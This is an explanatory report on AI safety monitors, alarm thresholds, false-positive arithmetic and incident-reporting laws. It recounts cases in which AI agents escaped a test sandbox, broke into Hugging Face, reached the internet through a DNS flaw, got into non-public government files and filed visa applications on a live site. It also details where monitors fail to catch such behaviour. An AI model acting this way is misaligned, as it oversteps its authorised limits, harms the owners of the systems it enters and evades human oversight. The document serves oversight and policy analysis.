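# Alarm thresholds and regulators' capacity to triage automated AI safety alerts

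## Automated AI safety alerts and the bodies that receive them

An automated AI safety alert is a notice from a piece of software, called a monitor, that an AI system may have done something harmful or something nobody asked it to do. The monitor reads the system's actions, outputs or reasoning and scores them for possible harm or misbehaviour. Developers rely on monitors because their newer products are agents, which run code, fill in forms and move files for hours with little supervision, faster than people could follow. Most alerts stay inside the company, but some of what they uncover goes to a regulator, a safety institute, an emergency office or the police, which then has to decide what to believe and how to respond.

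Several events in 2026 made this a practical matter for governments. In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* describes both incidents and adds that the Australian government learned of the June intrusion only on September 10, through an e-mail to a public mailbox. In May and August, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it should have used failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

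### From a score to a report

During a training run in September 2026, an OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports, citing OpenAI, that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

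Four automated layers can stand between an agent's action and that responder, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains how they work. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, in case they missed something. At layer 1, another AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools for deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. If that reviewer flags something, an investigative agent at layer 2 goes through the available transcripts, reconstructs the order of events and can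 run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. Advanced training runs like September's skip the probes and start at layer 1.

The monitor raises an alert when a score passes the alarm threshold. A person then has to check whether the alert is true. If it is, the company has to determine whether the matter meets the reporting threshold, the point at which a law, a contract or its own policy obliges it to tell someone outside the company. If the matter meets that threshold, or the company decides to report it anyway, a report goes to a receiving body.

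An alert indicates only that a score was high, so it differs from an incident report. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred.

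### Two thresholds that people confuse

If a monitor gives each action a score *s* between 0 and 1, it raises an alert whenever *s* is greater than the alarm threshold *t*. An engineer can change *t* in an afternoon, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 produces fewer alerts even though the agents behave the same way. The reporting threshold, by contrast, is a description of an event, usually in terms of harm done or control lost, so whether an event meets it does not depend on any score. A legislature may need a year to amend that description.

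A monitor can flag a serious incident that falls below a legal reporting threshold, and an incident that a government expects to hear about can go unnoticed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors. According to Business Today, these alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them). That alert would have been correct, and about something serious. Yet *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. The Australian government plainly expected to hear about the intrusion there, but it came to light only in a retrospective review weeks later. Changing a legal definition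 would not have led anyone to notice it in June.

A rule requiring developers to "report every alert" would send the receiving body all the false alarms along with the true ones. Broadening the legal definition of an incident would not help a monitor detect incidents in places it does not check.

Published guidance defines "incident" in different ways. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word for any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, so a near miss is one kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's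 limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's current term for AI.) It defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in a web page, do not count as uninstructed.

The September escape was probably a control incident under the American agencies' definition and, if it harmed nobody, a near miss under Wei and Heim's. The agencies' definition suits monitors better because monitors track actions and can detect an agent going where it isn't permitted. Any harm may appear much later and on somebody else's computers.

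Even with an agreed definition, incidents are hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the unsolved questions when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications, which might count as one incident, two (one in May and one in August) or 20. A monitor that scored every action might have raised hundreds of alerts.

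### OpenAI's alerts to its customers

One developer, OpenAI, already sends automated alerts outside the company. It runs what it calls misalignment monitoring on its Astra models, and customers can have the alerts sent to their own computers. OpenAI's technical guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, and its help page for ordinary users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, describe the system in enough detail to show what an unreviewed alert looks like to the recipient.

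The monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly in high-stakes situations, when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It reads both the model's reasoning and its actions. If it detects a possible problem, it raises a flag and, in some configurations, stops the conversation. The monitor covers requests through OpenAI's Responses interface, but automatic stopping works only where the system can recognise a later request as part of the same conversation. It does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks still apply to them.

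A webhook, an automatic message from one company's server to another's, notifies the customer of the alert. It contains an event number, the type of event, the time and an alert ID, but no description of what the agent did. The customer's software has to use the ID to fetch the alert, which gives a category of concern, the identifiers of the request and response, and a field showing whether OpenAI registered a block. The field for the reason can be empty, for example when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data. When filled, it contains a description of the category, but no transcript or findings. To learn what happened, the customer must match the identifiers against its own records.

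OpenAI states that a flag does not prove that the user violated policy or that the agent disobeyed, and that the monitor can both flag legitimate work and miss real problems. For example, an agent that deletes 10,000 customer records on request performs the same action as one that deletes them through a misunderstanding. The monitor can only infer what the customer wanted from the instructions and the surrounding conversation, so someone who knows the task has to review the flag.

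By then the deletion may be over. The monitor reviews actions asynchronously, while the agent works, instead of approving each one beforehand, so an action can finish before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping the conversation does not reverse completed actions. A positive entry in the field for blocks confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether its agent has stopped. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

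The alerts go to OpenAI's customers, either a business with an API project or the owner of a company's ChatGPT workspace. Neither document provides for sending an alert to a regulator or other public authority. A customer would also be far better able than a regulator to understand an alert, because the customer set the task and holds the records.

### Who receives reports

Public authorities get their information in another way. The main ones are these:

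- **European Union:** national regulators take reports of serious incidents under the AI Act, as Wei and Heim note, and the European Commission's AI Office takes those concerning the most capable general-purpose models.
- **California:** the Office of Emergency Services must run a reporting channel for developers and members of the public under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*.
- **New York:** a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers under the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.
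- **Illinois:** there is no confirmed recipient to name.
- **US federal government:** CISA takes the cyber-incident reports that the law requires, while centres at NIST and the NSA accept voluntary accounts of control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.
- **United Kingdom:** no dedicated statutory recipient exists for frontier AI incidents, although Shaffer Shane, in a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, urged the technology department to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to them.

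The federal entry may change soon. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer writes that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for flagging incidents to federal officials. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying other outlets' coverage, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish violations.

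No public source shows any of these bodies taking a live feed from a developer's monitors. They receive reports that someone at the developer (or, in California, possibly a member of the public) has decided to file. In October, Singapore asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately so that governments can understand events in real time. This is also a request for quick reports, and it leaves the company to decide whether there has been an incident.

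### Why send alerts directly?

A direct feed would send each alert to the receiving body as soon as the monitor raised it, and nobody at the developer could hold it back. This is attractive because notification can be slow under the current arrangement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, and The Straits Times reports that he committed to no deadline. OpenAI identified the Australian intrusion in August and told the Australians in September, which Lehane conceded should have been much quicker. Such a delay need not involve bad faith, since becoming confident takes time, but the company making that judgement is also the one that the news will embarrass.

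GovAI also observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. It recommends independent investigations and broader reporting duties that cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, but it does not call for an automated feed. Unlike a feed, a duty to report near misses depends on the developer to recognise and disclose them.

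The other argument is speed. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face case, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had originally breached Hugging Face's systems, so an authority that received it could have warned the company. This is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied, but it suggests that an alert can come early enough to be useful.

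A feed would leave the developer with more control than it first appears. The developer builds the monitor, chooses which traffic it covers and sets the alarm threshold, so it can filter before an alert exists even if it cannot filter afterwards. It would also have a new reason to do so if every alert went to a regulator. And a feed carries only what monitors catch. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those include many failures unrelated to disobedient agents, so the figure does not transfer directly, but the Australian case fits the pattern. A feed might have saved the weeks between August and September 10, but not the time before OpenAI knew.

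A body that receives automated alerts must first sort them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that high alert volumes already create significant overhead for the people who check them, even though those people work with the system every day. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad reporting rules can produce so many reports that they obscure the ones worth acting on. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the warning applies more strongly to raw alerts than to the reports the Forum has in mind.

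Context would be harder to supply than staff. If a regulator received the same alerts as OpenAI's customers, it would have an ID, a category and perhaps a reason, but no record of the task to compare them with. Without standing access to the developer's logs, it would have to ask the developer, who could then filter the information again. Taking alerts from a later stage would help, since an investigative agent's reconstruction is far more informative than a probe's score. But with each extra stage, more of the developer's own software filters what the regulator sees.

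Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government recipient needs security good enough for highly sensitive information, the technical competence to interpret it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They were writing about disclosures that people had thought through, and even for those they expected governments to need significant time and talent. A body receiving a live feed of automated alerts would need the same qualities at all hours, and nobody would have checked the alerts before they arrived.

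## Why most alerts are false, and what moving a threshold does

Before a receiving body acts on an unchecked alert, it needs to know how likely the alert is to be true. Precision is the share of a monitor's alerts that are true, and it depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of monitored sessions (each one continuous piece of work by an agent) that are of the kind sought. Sensitivity is the share of those sessions that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors that are themselves language models, instead reports the miss rate, which is 100% minus sensitivity.

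A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that one in every 1,000 harmless sessions triggers an alert, not that 999 in every 1,000 alerts are true. Because there are enormous numbers of harmless sessions, even this low rate can produce many false alerts.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

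The product in the numerator is the share of all sessions that are both reportable and flagged. The last product is the share that are harmless but flagged. Together, these two groups make up all the alerts.

A hypothetical developer's agents run 100 million sessions a day, of which 100 are truly reportable. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the reportable sessions. The monitor's false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100,000 of the other 99,999,900. Of the roughly 100,090 alerts a day, 90 are true, a precision of 0.09%.

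This monitor is reasonably good. An alert multiplies the odds that a session is reportable by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%), but the odds started at one in a million. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since it would add only ten true alerts and leave the 100,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

Now suppose the developer reviews every alert before sending any to the regulator, and the review keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. The regulator then receives about 1,081 reports a day, of which 81 are true and about 1,000 are false. Precision rises more than eightyfold, to 7.5%, or roughly one true report in 13. The review also discards nine true alerts, so 19 of the 100 reportable sessions now go unreported instead of 10.

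### When two checks make the same mistakes

Multiplying the error rates of two stages is valid only if their errors are independent. This means the reviewer must be no more likely to misjudge a harmless session that the monitor wrongly flagged than any other harmless session.

Suppose the developer measured its reviewer's 1% false-positive rate on ordinary sessions. If that reviewer saw all 100 million sessions, it would wrongly flag about a million, which could include all 100,000 that the monitor wrongly flagged. The review would then remove no false alerts, and precision would stay around 0.1%. If the errors overlapped less and the reviewer passed 20% of the false alerts, the regulator would get 81 true reports among about 20,081, or 0.4%. Overlap hardly changes the number of true alerts, because if each stage alone would catch 90 of the 100 reportable sessions, between 80 and 90 must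 pass both stages.

The two stages' errors are likely to overlap when both are language models reading the same transcript. An agent that probes a company's defences with permission looks much like one that does so without it, and the second model may well make the same mistake as the first. The remedy is to measure the stages together, on the alerts the first one raises.

Anthropic uses two stages in the classifier that decides whether its coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action without asking the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and the same model then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages read the same text apart from the final instruction. The filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from employees' everyday work. The second stage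 reduced this to 0.4%, leaving about 5% of the false flags.

The second stage also discarded true alerts. In 52 real cases that Anthropic had collected, the agent overstepped what its user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of these cases, and the two stages together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as agreed to by the user, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

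### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem a generation ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is.

Axelsson imagined a small office network with one security officer, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% of alarms are true. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson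 expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector much more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

The reviewed alerts in the example above have the false-positive rate Axelsson asked for, one in 100,000 (0.1% of 1%). Their precision is only 7.5% because the assumed base rate is one-twentieth of his.

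When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close. He admitted that his base rate was a guess, and so is the one in a million used here. The formula applies unchanged to AI agents, but nobody outside the developers can say what base rate to use. The base rate may also be unstable. If an update makes a model misbehave in the same way across thousands of sessions, the base rate and the precision of the alerts both jump that day.

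A detector with low precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later analysis of the same problem, notes that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals defeats the purpose of having the detector.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Raising the alarm threshold removes both false and true alerts. The table shows four threshold settings for a hypothetical monitor, applied to the same 100 million sessions, of which 100 are reportable.

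| Alarm threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Axelsson points out that every such curve starts at zero for both rates, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at 100% for both, where it flags everything. A detector that flags at random lies on the straight line between these ends, so a useful one has to lie above it. The curve typically rises steeply and then flattens, so each additional true alert brings more false alerts than the one before. Moving the threshold from "very high" to "high"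 adds 300 false alerts for each extra true one. Moving it from "high" to "medium" adds 3,000 for each extra true one, and moving it from "medium" to "low" adds 100,000.

Moving the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the developer needs a better monitor, for example one with more information about the task. A miss rate therefore means little without a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code classifier with synthetic misbehaviour, and that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic had given it more context about the user's environment, so a real improvement is plausible. But Anthropic published no false-positive rate for the strengthened version, and making a classifier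 stricter would also reduce its misses.

Benchmarks make precision look far better than it will be in use, because so many of their examples are harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a test from about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. One part has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. On an even mix like that, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 90%. In a day with 100 million real sessions, 100 of them reportable, the same monitor would raise about ten million false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 100,000 would be true.

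Pramod and colleagues report the fraction of harmful transcripts a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but a regulator needs to know how they perform at false-positive rates thousands of times lower, which small tests cannot show. To establish with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

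The monitors in the benchmark score suspicion from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives only whole-number scores, its threshold has at most ten settings, and moving it by one could multiply the alerts. Pramod and colleagues average several scores, which allows finer steps. They also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, every monitor they tested was poor at raising its first flag after the agent's first harmful step but before the harm was complete. Ordinary sensitivity figures count a flag as a success even if it comes too late.

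### Setting the threshold by cost

The curve shows which combinations of misses and false alarms are possible, but choosing among them requires some view of what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a session is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alert turns out to be false with probability 1 − *p*, so raising it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average. Staying silent costs *p* × C_FN. Raising the alert is cheaper when

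(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives the rule: alert when

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule assumes that only wrong decisions cause losses and that an alert comes in time to prevent the harm. It also requires the actual probability that a session is harmful. A monitor's score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such sessions are harmful, and an engineer has to check many past alerts to find out what share are.

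Suppose a false alarm costs 50 dollars of a reviewer's time and a miss costs 1 million dollars. The rule is then to raise an alert whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in 20,000. In the table, lowering the threshold from "high" to "medium" adds 90,000 false alerts and 30 true ones. About one in 3,000 of the extra alerts is true, so the change is worth making. Lowering it further to "low" adds only one true alert for every 100,000 false ones, which is too few to justify the extra review. Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong. At the "medium" setting, 99.91% of alerts are false, yet the developer spends about 5 million dollars a day on review and avoids 90 million dollars of harm.

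The two costs are hard to agree on, and who should set them is as much a political question as a technical one. In Canada, OpenAI was criticized for not telling the police about the ChatGPT activity of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. The federal AI minister told the company to strengthen its safeguards. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) quotes Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, who expects the change to produce more wrongful flags. He recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath. When a report goes to the police, most of the harm from a false alarm falls on an innocent person, and that harm is far greater than 50 dollars of staff time.

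### A fixed budget sets a different threshold

Many organisations set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can review. If the developer can review about 10,000 a day, it ranks all sessions by score and takes the top 10,000, which is the "high" setting in the table. It then catches 60 reportable sessions, compared with 90 under the cost rule. Missing those 30 sessions costs $30 million, while doing fewer reviews saves $4.5 million.

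Setting a budget also implies a price for a miss, even if nobody states it. With reviews at 50 dollars each, stopping at the "high" setting makes sense only if a miss costs between about 15,000 and 150,000 dollars. The developer should review fewer alerts if a miss costs less than that, and more if it costs more.

The two methods respond differently to growth. If the number of sessions doubles while the agents and the monitor stay the same, the cost rule leaves the threshold unchanged and the number of alerts doubles. Under a fixed budget, the threshold has to rise, so the monitor catches a smaller share of the harmful sessions. Axelsson expected the volume of logs to grow faster than the number of intrusions, and a budget set for last year's traffic gets tighter every month as volume grows. A sudden rise in misbehaviour has a similar effect, because the same number of reviews has to cover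 more true cases.

### Very large harms

When a miss costs vastly more than a false alarm, the rule's threshold is about the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss (C_FP ÷ C_FN), so if a miss becomes ten times as costly, the threshold falls to about a tenth of its previous value. If a miss costs 100 million dollars, the threshold falls to one in 2 million, and the "low" setting, which produces a million alerts a day, becomes worthwhile.

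Even that setting leaves about 99 million sessions unflagged, one of them reportable. Reviewing them all would cost about 5 billion dollars a day, so under the cost rule, flagging everything is better if a miss costs more than that. Hardly anyone believes that an ordinary reportable event does that much damage, but a missed event would have the same expected cost if it had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a 5-trillion-dollar catastrophe. Some people who worry about advanced AI would put the chance higher.

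The derivation is sound, but its inputs become unrealistic at that scale. No developer could buy 100 million competent reviews a day at 50 dollars each. Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of alerts rises, because it delays somebody who might be reading a true one, and people who see almost nothing but false alarms respond to alerts less. No monitor can reliably tell a risk of one in 50 million from one in 500 million, though the rule would treat them differently. For the worst harms, it seems more sensible to set a fixed number of reviews, use them on the sessions that could do the most damage, and rely on safeguards that do not need a person to read an alert in time.

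### What developers have published

The largest published count comes from a 2026 search in which Anthropic scanned 481 million past transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then used its own models, along with tools for examining a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened. The search found four models that had reached the open internet, about one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. This ratio shows how much material a sensitive first stage can pass on when the event sought is very rare, but it would be an unfair measure of an everyday monitor because a first pass of this kind is meant to be broad.

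Anthropic's routine monitoring leaves far fewer cases for people to review. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report, writes that a second stage filters out false positives, after which researchers read about 50 agent transcripts a week by hand. That number could result from a well-chosen threshold, or it could be as many as the researchers have time to read. If time is the limit, the number would stay at about 50 even in a week when far more had gone wrong.

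*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on filters that block dangerous requests, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. This rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.05%. At 100 million exchanges a day, a 0.05% refusal rate would still mean 50,000 refusals.

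A false-positive rate can vary greatly depending on what is counted. The Claude Code classifier's 0.4% rate is for single tool calls. If errors were independent, a session with 200 such calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the classifier, contained a block, though some of these blocks were presumably justified. A regulator comparing two developers' rates would need to know whether each had counted actions, sessions or users.

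Precision figures from real use are rarer, but Anthropic has published something close to one. In May and June 2026, it used a model to grade Claude Code sessions for harm after its safety systems had flagged them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used the automatic classifier and in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the remaining flags were not all mistakes, since some sessions contained lesser harm. If only serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for counts as a true alert, more than nine in ten flags were false, much as in the worked example.

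Another check found no true cases. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 133 million exchanges passed through with no flags recorded, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that staff then read 62 conversations flagged as high-risk, excluding those from authorised testing, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Zero out of 62 is compatible with a precision of up to about 5%. The 11 months without alerts are more worrying, because to an outsider they would have looked the same as 11 months without misuse.

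Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision because it requires finding events that the monitor missed. OpenAI's random 5% sample of what its probes let through is a sensible check. But in the worked example, the monitor misses ten reportable sessions a day. A 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would contain one of them every two days on average, and a reviewer would have to spot it among five million harmless ones. OpenAI publishes no error rates in its guide to the alerts it sends customers.

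Developers therefore measure sensitivity on collected or invented cases, and the result depends heavily on which cases they use. For the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% on its 52 real cases and 11% on 1,053 dangerous commands that it planted in a later study. A stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found a miss rate of 81%. Its prompts covered routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Another Claude model labelled the 253 resulting actions, with some human checking. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows certain kinds automatically. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70%.

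This is a second-hand account of one small test on tasks chosen to be difficult, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The classifier flagged 49 actions, of which 27 were harmful, a precision of 55%. That is far higher than any precision in the worked example, but picking actions at random would have done just as well, because 56% of all the actions in the test were harmful.

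## Severity tiers and reporting deadlines

In July 2025 Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, and the laws and guidance written since have not produced one. Most of these texts sort events into severity tiers, which are classes that share a reporting deadline and a level of response. Once a developer's staff have confirmed an alert, they have to work out which tier the event falls into, if any. The answer can differ between the EU, California and the US federal government.

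### What the rules require

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists the main deadlines in California and the EU. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) adds the deadlines in the EU's AI Act itself.

| Rules | Deadline and event | Clock starts when the developer | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | 2 days: critical infrastructure or widespread infringement; 10 days: death; 15 days: other serious incidents | becomes aware of the incident | National regulator |
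| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days: critical infrastructure; 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days: death; 15 days: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours: critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days: any critical safety incident | discovers the risk (24 hours) or the incident (15 days) | Police or other suitable authority (24 hours); Office of Emergency Services (15 days) |
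| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours: incidents much like California's | determines that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| US federal key practices | No deadline (voluntary): control incidents and near misses | No clock | Centres at NIST and the NSA |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report such incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines in days for these reports. It also requires an update at least every four weeks while an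 incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show compliance in some other way.

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are deaths or injuries caused by the developer losing control of a model or by an outsider gaining access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run a copy). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

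As Kodama and Chen quote the statute, the 24-hour deadline applies only if the threat to life comes from a critical safety incident, meaning one of the four kinds of event above. If an agent nearly killed someone but neither deceived its developer nor hurt anybody, the event would seem to fall outside both deadlines.

Kodama and Chen call New York's law quite similar to California's, apart from its shorter deadline and its requirement for more detailed safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul's office, announcing the law in December 2025, said the 72 hours start with the determination that an incident occurred, which could be well after someone first suspects one. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), Illinois also followed California's model. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first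 in the country to require outside safety auditors, but gives no deadline for incident reports.

The federal practices of October 2026 supplement these duties. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, developers should meet their legal obligations first and volunteer anything else afterwards. The agencies want the voluntary accounts to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it got into. According to The Vanguard USA, they also advise developers to tell the public as early as feasible.

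### Harm, danger and behaviour

Most of the legal tiers depend on harm that has already happened. This keeps the number of reports low and makes each one easy to justify, but the report may come too late to prevent anything. It may not come at all, because the developer often cannot see the harm. If a model gives someone real help with a biological weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation but does not know what the person did next.

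*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer should report before any harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

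A tier based on imminent risk brings reports in earlier, but it requires someone to predict what would have happened next. The federal definition of a near miss has this problem, because two careful engineers could disagree about which risks were "reasonably foreseeable".

Rules based on behaviour don't require anyone to predict harm or wait for it to happen. Gomez and colleagues identify only one such trigger in the AI Act and California's SB 53, which is SB 53's clause on deception. The five-day tier in the EU Code is close to being another because it covers the theft of model weights, which can happen before anyone is hurt.

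The federal definition of a control incident is based entirely on behaviour, and the limits an agent oversteps can be implicit or written. The National Law Review lists examples that don't involve hacking: operating physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders, exploiting a weakness created by human error, and making unauthorised payments. A control incident originates in the AI system, while an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system, and a single event can be both.

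TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition for leaving out actions that an attacker induced. Mitiga sells protection to potential victims, but the criticism has some force, because a company whose data an agent has destroyed is no better off if a hacker was to blame. The agencies have a reason for the exclusion, since a tricked agent and a disobedient one need different repairs. But a developer may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved, so a tier that depends on the cause works better for sorting finished investigations than for deciding whether an incident needs an urgent call.

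### The Hugging Face breach

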